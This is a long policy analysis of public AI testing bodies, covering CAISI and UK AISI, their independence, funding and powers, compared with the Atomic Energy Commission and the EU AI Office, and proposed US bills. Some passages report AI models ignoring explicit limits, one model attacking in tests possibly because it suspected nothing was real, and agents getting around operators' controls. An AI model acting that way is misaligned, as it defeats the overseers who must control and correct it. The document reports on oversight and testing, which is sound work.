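Some people argued to AP that a closer tie to the White House could help CAISI by bringing it more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI lacked influence while it sat deep inside the Commerce Department. Transformer describes the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as the result of a struggle among people who had influence with the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Fall received a briefing on what the models could do, but he was not one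 of those people. When the White House launched Gold Eagle in July, a program to coordinate reports of security flaws across the government, it did not name CAISI as a participant.

UK AISI is evidence for this argument. It still publishes, even though its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, as interim director.

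A testing body can work closely with politicians without being silenced, as long as they can't stop it from telling others what it finds. Leung can take a worrying result to the prime minister, which gives the result more force. If CAISI's staff report to a White House office that also decides what they may publish, the president gets the result but Congress and the public may not. The informal arrangement makes this worse, because nobody outside can tell who gave an instruction or whether it was lawful.

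### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb program, had more trouble with its mission than with political interference. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible both for encouraging the new industry and for licensing its reactors so that they did not endanger the public.

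These duties conflicted almost at once. In 1956 a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told the commission that there was not enough evidence to be sure that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit, could run safely. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and declined to release the panel's report. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the panel by law and making its reports on reactor licenses public. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, without harming anyone outside the plant. The accident only partly vindicated the critics, because the cause was a loose metal plate that the builders had added late as a safety measure.

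In the early 1970s the argument shifted to emergency cooling systems, which are meant to flood a reactor's core if the normal coolant escapes. In small-scale tests in Idaho, most of the emergency water failed to reach the core. The commission kept licensing plants under interim rules, and at hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted those rules. The division that controlled funding for safety research also developed new reactors, and its priority was a new breeder reactor. The regulators therefore depended on the promoters for their evidence. The commission had also withheld a study from the mid-1960s that estimated far more damage from a severe accident than an earlier estimate had.

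The commission's defenders replied that the Idaho apparatus was too small to represent a real plant, and that no commercial reactor accident had killed a member of the public. They could also point out that the commission had separated its regulatory staff from its development staff in 1961. It is hard to prove that a commission without the promotional duty would have built safer reactors. But having to both promote and regulate nuclear power gave the commission a reason to hide bad news, and once people learned that it had hidden some, they had good grounds to distrust its reassurances.

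The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which got its own research office, and development to the Energy Research and Development Administration. Distrust of the AEC was part of the reason, but Presidents Nixon and Ford also wanted one agency to develop every source of energy after the oil embargo of 1973, and a commission devoted to atomic energy no longer fitted that plan.

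After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the promotional outlook from before the split still influenced the NRC. Later critics made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no stake in nuclear power had little reason to approve anything. A regulator held responsible only for accidents may undervalue the benefits of what it blocks. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

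### Whether the Commerce Department has the same conflict

Commerce describes its main mission as creating the conditions for economic growth and opportunity, which Transformer notes could put the department at odds with CAISI's work on safety. The conflict is milder than the AEC's in one way, because CAISI cannot license anything and so cannot approve a dangerous model to help an industry. It can still choose easy tests or keep quiet about bad results, and its superiors can encourage it to. Weeks led the same department when he defended AD-X2 on commercial grounds.

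Commerce does not always favor the companies. It blocked Mythos and Fable for nearly three weeks. The danger in that case was that the department might act against a company for political reasons while its technical experts took no part.

The leading bill to write CAISI into law would bring the conflict between evaluating AI and promoting it into the center. The House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in its draft of 16 June, directs the center to measure the risks of AI systems and also to "ensure continued leadership" by the United States in AI research, development and evaluation. A director with both duties who found a serious flaw in the best American model would face an awkward choice about how prominently to report it. Congress could avoid this by limiting the second duty to leadership in evaluation.

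Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of NIST, or out of Commerce altogether. The House draft would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether the center should become a separate agency within the department. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, where it would license the organizations that audit AI models. According to Transformer, members of the House science committee have also discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War department.

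None of these options is free of the problem. The Energy Department has secure laboratories and experience with weapons, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and in 1977 it absorbed the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional functions. The War Department buys AI and has quarreled with a supplier over safeguards, so it would be testing products it wants to use. The State Department has diplomats who could negotiate over AI with other countries, but it would have to build most of its technical capacity from nothing. A standalone agency would have the fewest conflicting duties but, at first, the least political support.

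### Capture by industry

A public body is captured when it comes to serve the companies it should oversee. Companies can gain influence without bribery, through the people the body hires, the information it depends on and the money it spends.

Both past and future jobs at AI developers can compromise a tester's independence. A tester who came from a developer may share its assumptions about which risks are serious, own its stock, or be reluctant to embarrass old colleagues. A tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This may be the only way to recruit them, but it means many testers will always be about to leave for the companies they test.

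Developers can also influence evaluators through information, which is harder to see. The developer supplies the model and knows which tests it is likely to fail, and officials who will need the developer's cooperation again may learn not to ask for too much. The House draft would give developers more leverage, because information that a developer gives the center could become public only with the developer's consent, and no government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. The drafters included these limits because companies would share less if they expected regulators to use the information against them. But a developer could then try to block publication of an unwelcome assessment by arguing that it reveals what the company supplied.

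The Food and Drug Administration shows how a regulator can come to depend on industry money without any company paying for a particular verdict. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to speed up its reviews, and these now cover about two-thirds of its spending on regulating human drugs. The agency negotiates the program with the industry every five years, including the deadlines for reviews. Supporters fairly point out that patients get useful drugs sooner, but the fees still give the agency a reason to treat the industry as a customer.

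A public evaluator that excluded people from industry to protect its independence would have trouble testing models. The techniques for getting past a model's safeguards change within months, and many of the people who know them learned them at AI developers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Excluding him would have made CAISI more independent of industry but less able to find flaws in models.

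Rules about testers' conduct seem better than rules about their past employers. Testers could be required to sell their shares, stay out of tests of a former employer's models for two years, and wait some months before joining a company whose models they had examined. Each rule would shrink the pool of recruits, so the government would have to pay more. The House draft would help a little by letting the center hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual pay rules, at salaries as high as the Vice President's.

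A company's support for a public evaluator doesn't prove that the company has captured it. In June 2026 OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may have wanted a competent examiner, or preferred civilian scientists to security officials who could delay its releases, or both. The test of CAISI's independence is what it does when its results would cost OpenAI money.

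### What a statute can protect, and at what price

The House science committee unanimously approved the bill to codify CAISI in June 2026. Transformer argues that putting the center into law would help protect it from politics, but the draft's terms suggest that the protection would be weak.

| Protection | House draft of 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Founding statute | Yes, but it lapses after five years |
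| Choice of director | The Commerce Secretary appoints, acting through the department's under secretary for standards |
| Fixed term | None |
| Limit on removal | None |
| Money | Up to $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate |
| Publication of model assessments | At the director's discretion |
| Access to the White House | A place in its AI policy discussions, and a right to send advice directly |

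Under this law, the administration could still have removed Burns after four days. It would have had more difficulty ignoring the center, because the director would have a right to take part when the White House convened agencies on AI policy. The director, rather than Cairncross, would also decide whether to publish. But a director who can lose the job at any time might not use that discretion against the White House's wishes.

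The statute itself does little to weaken democratic control, because it moves decisions from the president to Congress, which is also elected. Five Democratic senators asked for a statute in August 2026, complaining that the administration was restricting models through an unpredictable "black-box" process, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. However, a detailed statute becomes outdated, and Congress may take years to correct it. Having the statute expire after five years forces lawmakers to reconsider it, but also allows the center's opponents to close the center by letting the statute lapse.

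Fixed terms and limits on removal have a greater drawback. A newly elected president may inherit an official with different views and be unable to replace them. This was the core of Truman's objection to the first NSF bill. The Supreme Court has also made such limits less secure. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without good cause, but in *Seila Law* (2020) it struck down the same protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member, in March 2025, and his lawyers asked the Court to overrule the 1935 decision. The justices let him keep her out of office while they considered the case, and most of them sounded sympathetic to him at the hearing in December 2025.

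The head of a testing body may be easier to protect from removal than the head of a regulator. *Seila Law* left room for Congress to protect lower-ranking officers with narrow duties and no policymaking power. A CAISI director who answers to the Commerce Secretary and only tests models might fit that exception, though no court has said so. The exception would probably no longer apply if Congress also let the director license or stop models, which is another reason to separate measurement from enforcement.

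A fixed term does not help if nobody holds the post. The law gives the NSF's director a six-year term, but by July 2026 the agency had been without a director for more than a year, according to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*. At the hearing covered in that article, Democrats alleged that the White House was interfering in the agency's grants, which Kratsios denied. Congress could require a named career scientist to run CAISI during a vacancy, so that the administration would gain nothing by leaving the post empty.

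Choosing between annual appropriations and fees largely means choosing whom the body will depend on. Appropriations let Congress punish it for an unpopular finding, but they also let voters' representatives decide how much funding it deserves. Fees remove that yearly decision but make the body dependent on the companies that pay them. A compulsory levy, with a formula set in statute, would at least prevent developers from bargaining over the amount. Even guaranteed funding helps only if the official in charge is willing to spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget, but in February 2025 its acting director declined the next payment.

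A duty to publish would have addressed the problem of June 2026 most directly. It takes away elected officials' power to decide what the public learns, which they sometimes have good reason to want. For example, a full account of how a model broke into a power company's network could help the next attacker. The statute could require a public summary of every assessment within a fixed time, with the dangerous details in a classified annex for Congress, and could require anyone who withholds a summary to give written reasons.

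An administration can get around even a legal duty to publish. Congress requires the Pentagon office that independently tests new weapons to publish its annual reports online. In 2026 the office took all its public reports off its website and put them behind a login for cardholders (Army Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from the reports. The Defense Secretary had already ordered cuts that reduced the office's staff by about 74%.

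Somebody therefore has to enforce the duty. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). As a member of the minority, she could do little. Since the midterm elections she has been in line to chair the committee, and she told FedScoop that she wants laws that are "more prescriptive" about how agencies spend their money (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*). A chair can usually subpoena documents, but a chair from a different majority might not want to.

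## Testing by public institutes that cannot compel

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to cooperate in the way a committee chair can subpoena a government department. Most leading American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights to itself, and the institutes can test an unreleased one only if the developer agrees.

### Two institutes and their means

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute describes its task as building a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and informing governments about them. It tests models before and after release and funds outside research. It studies cyberattacks, whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, whether people could control a system that did not, and how AI systems influence their users. It also gives away many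 of its tools, including Inspect, a program for running evaluations.

CAISI works on a narrower set of risks, mainly cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It also evaluates foreign models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made it the industry's main US government contact for testing commercial AI.

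| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Science department | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Money per year | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of UK AISI's total |
| Right to demand a model | None | None |
| Publishes assessments of models | Yes | Not since June 2026 |

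UK AISI has almost six times as much funding as CAISI according to Transformer, and about eight times as much according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The estimates differ mostly because they count CAISI's money differently. If a pound is worth about $1.30, UK AISI's £66 million is roughly $86 million. The AP counts only CAISI's allocation of $10 million a year, which makes the British budget between eight and nine times as large. Transformer adds a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies pay for new technology. CAISI is spreading the loan over two years, so it has about $15 million in 2026, and the ratio drops to just under six. The higher ratio is the better guide to the long run, because the loan will run out.

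The American allocation has barely changed since the institute began. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute* reports that Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 to set it up, and that two House members asked for another $10 million without success. Britain is spending more. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI but did not say how many years it would cover. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million for CAISI, slightly more than UK AISI's budget before that increase.

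### From the agreement to the finding

OpenAI and Anthropic first signed testing agreements with the American institute in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements as covering tests before and after release, joint research, and information sharing. UK AISI has its own arrangements, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and says that working closely with companies has given it privileged access to how they develop their models.

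Developers often remove some or all of the safeguards from the models they give to CAISI. A released model usually has filters that block dangerous requests, and testing with them on shows what an ordinary user could get from it. Testers also need to know what an attacker could get by defeating the filters or stealing the model, and how the model behaves when nothing stops it, so they test with the filters off too.

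The institute then reports the problems it found to the developer, which decides whether to fix them. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. The institute can also tell other parts of its government. CAISI does this through the TRAINS Taskforce, and UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organizations defend their networks.

CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments of particular models, but it still publishes general guidance. In October 2026 it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for cases in which an AI agent in training or testing acts without instruction and gets around its operator's controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that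 they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. The guidance draws on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, so some of what it learns still reaches the public, though readers can't tell which company's model did what.

### What the tests have found

In UK AISI's tests with the safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra had an attack rate of 29.2%, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate doesn't measure the risk from the product OpenAI sells, which has filters. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter stopped 95% of such attacks by either model. Astra would then succeed in about 1.5% of runs and Sol in about 0.3%. Both models would be much safer, but Astra would still be between four and five times as likely as Sol to complete the attack. A company that relies on filters therefore needs better ones for a model that behaves worse without them.

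The simulation may have overstated how often Astra would attack on a real network. UK AISI thought it possible that Astra attacked partly because it suspected that nothing was real.

Institutes need no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to NIST. UK AISI has also tested it, along with another open-weight model, GLM-5.2. It found that on cyber tasks the two performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

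This result may be more useful to a government than any single model's score, because it suggests how long defenders have to prepare. If the gap held for Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, an open model with similar cyber skills would appear between January and early April 2027. Astra may be too large an advance for the pattern to hold, and similar test scores don't guarantee similar performance in a real attack. Still, hospitals and water companies would be unwise to assume they have years to prepare.

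The institutes have all the access they want to open models, but even less influence over them than over closed ones. The developer of a closed model can fix a reported flaw for every user at once, but once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't make them install a safer version.

Methods for testing agents are also immature. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, told the AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for something as simple as booking a flight. Older tests check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so an agent could pass after making a serious mistake along the way. To catch such mistakes, the tester has to read the whole record of what the agent did.

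### What the findings changed

The clearest evidence that government testing changes models is the list of vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic credit to UK AISI in their own documents. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This evidence does not show how serious the flaws were, or whether the companies would have found them anyway. But outsiders who attack models differently tend to find different flaws, and companies have little reason to credit a government tester for worthless work.

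The lack of credit for CAISI in those documents is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because some of its testing happens in classified settings and a company could not describe those results publicly. CAISI's small staff would explain the lack of credit equally well.

Cases in which an institute's results changed a release decision are harder to find. UK AISI found that Astra sometimes ignored explicit limits, but OpenAI still released it, with restrictions. OpenAI later dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over a similar fault. UK AISI's finding may have made OpenAI more alert to the problem, but nobody has shown that it led to the decision to drop the later model. In the United States, CAISI played only a peripheral part when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6, as it had with Mythos and Fable.

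UK AISI seems to have more influence inside its own government. Transformer reports that the institute's work feeds into British regulation, and ministers have been willing to pay for more of it. The 2026 Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The new unit deals with the kind of behavior UK AISI had been testing for, so the institute's work may have been one of several reasons for the funding.

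Some members of Parliament think this is not enough. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out that the institute's testing before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualized images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of those images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law, according to Westminster Brief. Dodds's example is a fair objection to treating UK AISI as a general safety check. It is weaker evidence against the quality of the institute's tests, because even if they had found the fault in advance, the institute could only have asked xAI to correct it.

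UK AISI has been slower to answer to Parliament than to ministers. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when members were away. The scheduling dispute is minor, but the committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and the institute still needs to answer questions about its test results after publishing them.

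### The American order and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 was supposed to make American testing more systematic. Its text in the Federal Register gave officials 60 days from 2 June 2026 to design two linked processes. One is the classified cyber benchmark, and a model that reaches its threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework for developers, which works roughly as follows:

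1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as covered, and the director of the NSA decides.
2. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose partners that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

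The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners receive the model, possibly some time before the public does. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary, but only as someone to consult. It doesn't name CAISI, although Transformer reports that officials expect the center to play a "crucial" role.

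Early access is useful mainly because it gives defenders time. If a new model can find a flaw in software that banks use, the banks would want to fix it before anyone else has the model. The order also created a clearinghouse, under the Treasury Secretary, through which companies and agencies can find software flaws, check them and distribute repairs. The order does less to address other dangers. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not become a covered model for being unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

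The administration finished the framework at the start of August. An official confirmed this on 3 August and announced a meeting with companies for the next day, but gave no details of the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and there has been no sign of a release since.

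The usual reasons for keeping test questions confidential apply to the benchmark itself but not to the framework's basic terms, such as who may see a model, how long an assessment takes and what a developer can do if it disagrees. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists highlights the choice of trusted partners, for which the order has no public criteria. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and an excluded company can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked political connections. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on the work a partner does.

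It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is. TechTarget raises the concern that companies selling to federal agencies or bidding for government contracts may not feel free to refuse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further, saying that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If this is right, the United States already has something close to licensing, without published standards or a clear right of appeal.

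### Sharing tests among countries

Several governments have institutes like these, and they face many of the same technical problems. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco later that year. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and has published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluating AI.

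The closest cooperation has been between Britain and the United States. Their institutes jointly tested models before release in 2024, and NIST has announced another joint exercise since both institutes were renamed. Joint testing lets each institute check the other's methods. If they get different scores for the same model, they learn that the score depends on how the test is set up.

An international evaluation consortium would let governments pool staff, tests and computing, and negotiate with developers as a group. Smaller countries would gain the most, since they could not afford an institute like the UK AISI. A consortium would also be harder to refuse, because a developer that can turn away one institute with little consequence might hesitate to offend twenty governments whose citizens and agencies buy its products.

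The obstacle is trust between the members. A government will share a measurement method more readily than a classified test based on its knowledge of another state's weapons. Developers would worry that theft becomes more likely with each additional country that has access to an unreleased model. The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, could also stop the arrangement by telling those companies not to take part. As a compromise, a single member with secure facilities could test each model and the others could accept its results. The members would first have to agree on what makes a good test, and the network's list of practices is a start.

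### Whether consent gets better access

Defenders of voluntary testing argue that a developer who agrees to a test will provide more than a law could force it to. A statute can require a company to hand over a model and certain documents, but it is harder to require its engineers to explain what worries them, point out where earlier versions failed, or prepare a version without safeguards at short notice. Companies that expect a regulator to use the results against them will have lawyers review every answer, and may avoid writing down their doubts. Agreements are also easier to change than statutes, which matters when the models change every few months.

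The record partly supports this argument. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations without any power to demand a model, and both institutes have tested models months before a law could have applied to them. But developers had other reasons to cooperate. When the British institute took its present name in 2025, DSIT published a statement from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He promised to keep working closely with the institute and looked forward to exploring how Anthropic's assistant Claude could help British agencies deliver public services. A company that hopes to sell to a government has a reason to stay on good terms with that government's testers, but that reason may disappear if the sale falls through.

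The power to compel companies also need not end their cooperation. Bank examiners can demand a bank's records, but they learn much of what they know by talking with its staff, who cooperate partly because they know the examiners could insist. A similar power over AI companies might improve voluntary access if officials rarely used it, although it could make companies more guarded if officials used it often or for political ends.

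The main weakness of testing by consent is that the developer can withdraw it. Reports in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from UK AISI showed that even the stronger institute is exposed to this risk. The relationship did not collapse, and in October the Treasury announced that both companies would help provide up to £200 million in AI model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory. But a government that wants such gifts, as well as access to the next model, is in a poor position to insist on a test the developer doesn't want.

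A developer can also allow the test and then ignore the result. An institute's main defense is to publish the result, because customers, investors and legislators may react even if the company does not. The silence imposed on CAISI is therefore more damaging than its small budget. The AP contrasts AI with cars, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests before publishing the results and setting national safety standards. That agency can obtain a car without the manufacturer's help and turn what it learns into a rule, but CAISI cannot do either with an unreleased model.

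Voluntary testing seems to work best for finding flaws that a developer would want to fix anyway, such as a filter gap that would embarrass the company if criminals found it first. It is least reliable when the right response to a result would be to delay a profitable release.

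## The power to license, correct or stop a model

A government needs legal power over a developer to ensure that it delays a profitable release when test results warrant it. The European Commission has had such power since August 2026. Congress has not given it to any American agency. The Trump administration still held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and members of Congress have since proposed several ways to establish the power in law.

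### Evidence and appeal

A law can let officials demand information, order a correction, withhold approval or stop a model in an emergency. These powers burden developers to very different degrees, so the evidence needed to use them and the rights of appeal should also differ.

To demand test records, officials should need only a good reason to think the records bear on a legal duty or a serious risk. A company loses little by handing them over if the officials keep them confidential. The company should be able to ask a judge to narrow a demand that is irrelevant or too broad, but the judge has to rule quickly, because the records may concern a model that is already running.

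Before ordering a correction, officials should have to identify a specific fault and the duty it breaches. If a filter lets through requests for help with cyberattacks, for example, they can show the requests that got past it. The developer should see this evidence and have a chance to propose a different repair. A court should be able to examine the facts as well as the procedure.

Prior approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show that its model is safe enough. Officials can refuse without proving that anything is wrong. A published standard, a deadline and written reasons are therefore essential, since an applicant can't contest a refusal without knowing what it had to show. Few judges could reassess the technical evidence, so a panel of specialists might rehear that part of the case and leave questions of law to a court.

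In an emergency, officials may have to act on incomplete evidence. They should have to show that the possible harm is grave and imminent, but not that it is certain. The appeal can come after the order but must come within days, and the order should lapse unless a judge renews it.

### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

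These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office does the enforcement work, and a case can proceed as follows:

1. The office notices a problem through its own monitoring, a complaint from a company that builds on the model, or an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
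2. It requests documents from the developer, stating the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline.
3. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the office can evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access, including to source code.
4. The Commission can tell the developer to meet its obligations, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require measures to reduce a risk if the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.
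5. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties, withholds information or access, or ignores a required measure. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, about eleven days' sales. A company that sells little besides AI might rather pay that than withdraw its best model. Google earns most of its money from other businesses, so 3% of its turnover could exceed what a model earns in Europe.

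The Act provides for correction after release, not licensing, so a developer can put a model on the European market without anyone's permission. It also gives regulators little power over a model that a company uses only inside its American offices, although some of the worst incidents of 2026 began with models in training or testing.

Well before it could enforce these duties, the office issued guidelines on which companies and models the Act covers. It also brought in independent experts to write a code of practice, which was published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has the same legal duties and must find another way to show that it meets them.

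The European Commission has conflicting roles, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. It both promotes and polices European AI, and it negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the developers are based. But its procedure is public, and companies know which court can hear their objections.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

American developers had neither assurance in 2026. Anthropic had to halt access to its Mythos and Fable models on 12 June because of export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access resumed the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

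The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but several other people influenced it. Transformer names seven officials who took part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos, including the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and the White House staff secretary. CAISI's director was not among them, but he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Later, the Treasury Secretary and the president's chief of staff pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while the deputy director of the National Economic Council pushed for terms more favorable to industry.

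CAISI's tests had little effect on the decision, and because it had to stop publishing assessments in June, outsiders had no official assessment to judge the order against. The Pentagon had broken with Anthropic in February, so some people were bound to suspect a political motive. Two of the president's most senior officials tried to reopen access, which suggests the order was not simply a vendetta, but published reasons for it would have been better evidence.

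Holding anyone to account would be difficult. Congress can question the Commerce Secretary, but presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest advisers need not testify. The courts could do little either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company would have to challenge a decision on narrower grounds, such as a violation of the Constitution. Congress wrote that exemption for a system meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, where secrecy and speed matter, not for one that decides whether a product is safe enough to sell.

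The delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed even less of a procedure. The administration held the model back and then approved it, although no federal law required OpenAI to obtain approval. No law therefore set a standard for approval, a deadline or a right of appeal.

The administration has a reasonable defense. The models had new and alarming cyber capabilities, Congress had provided no better tool, and Anthropic's customers lost access for less than three weeks. An official who believes that a model could help attackers break into hospitals can't wait for a statute. This defense will be weaker next time, because the government has had months to write down what it would do. LawAI, a legal research group, similarly argued that the Fable episode showed the need for a federal law.

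### The bills before Congress

Four proposals would create such a law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal. The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The oldest of the four is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat.

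| | FRONTIER, revised | SAFE | MONITOR | Hawley–Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the body sits | Commerce | Commerce, with a large role for CAISI | Commerce | Energy |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations in the July text, with heavier duties for the biggest spenders | Frontier models, before internal or outside use | Advanced models, before release | Over 10^26 training operations |
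| What it may order | Reports, outside audits, emergency suspension | Safety standards, limits on growth in capabilities, a block on release, an emergency halt | No release without a license | Handover of code, weights and other material for testing |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary, for a suspension in the July text | Commerce Secretary, for a block or halt | The new regulator, using private verifiers' tests | Energy Secretary |
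| State law | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | No clause overriding it |
| Status, December 2026 | Original bill introduced in July; revision announced in November | Discussion draft | Announced in the Senate on 3 December | Introduced in 2025; sponsors seeking a vote |

According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold counts the original training run and any later substantial modification, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model covered by the threshold. The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). A new Under Secretary would run the system day to day. Under the July text, the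 Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, which would give the regulator little protection from political pressure.

Hashim and colleagues consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three Commerce bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. Officials could write rules about reporting and auditing and stop a model that threatened a catastrophe, but they would have less power over a serious fault that fell short of that. The revision Trahan summarized in November adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and a week after her summary Trahan had not released new bill text.

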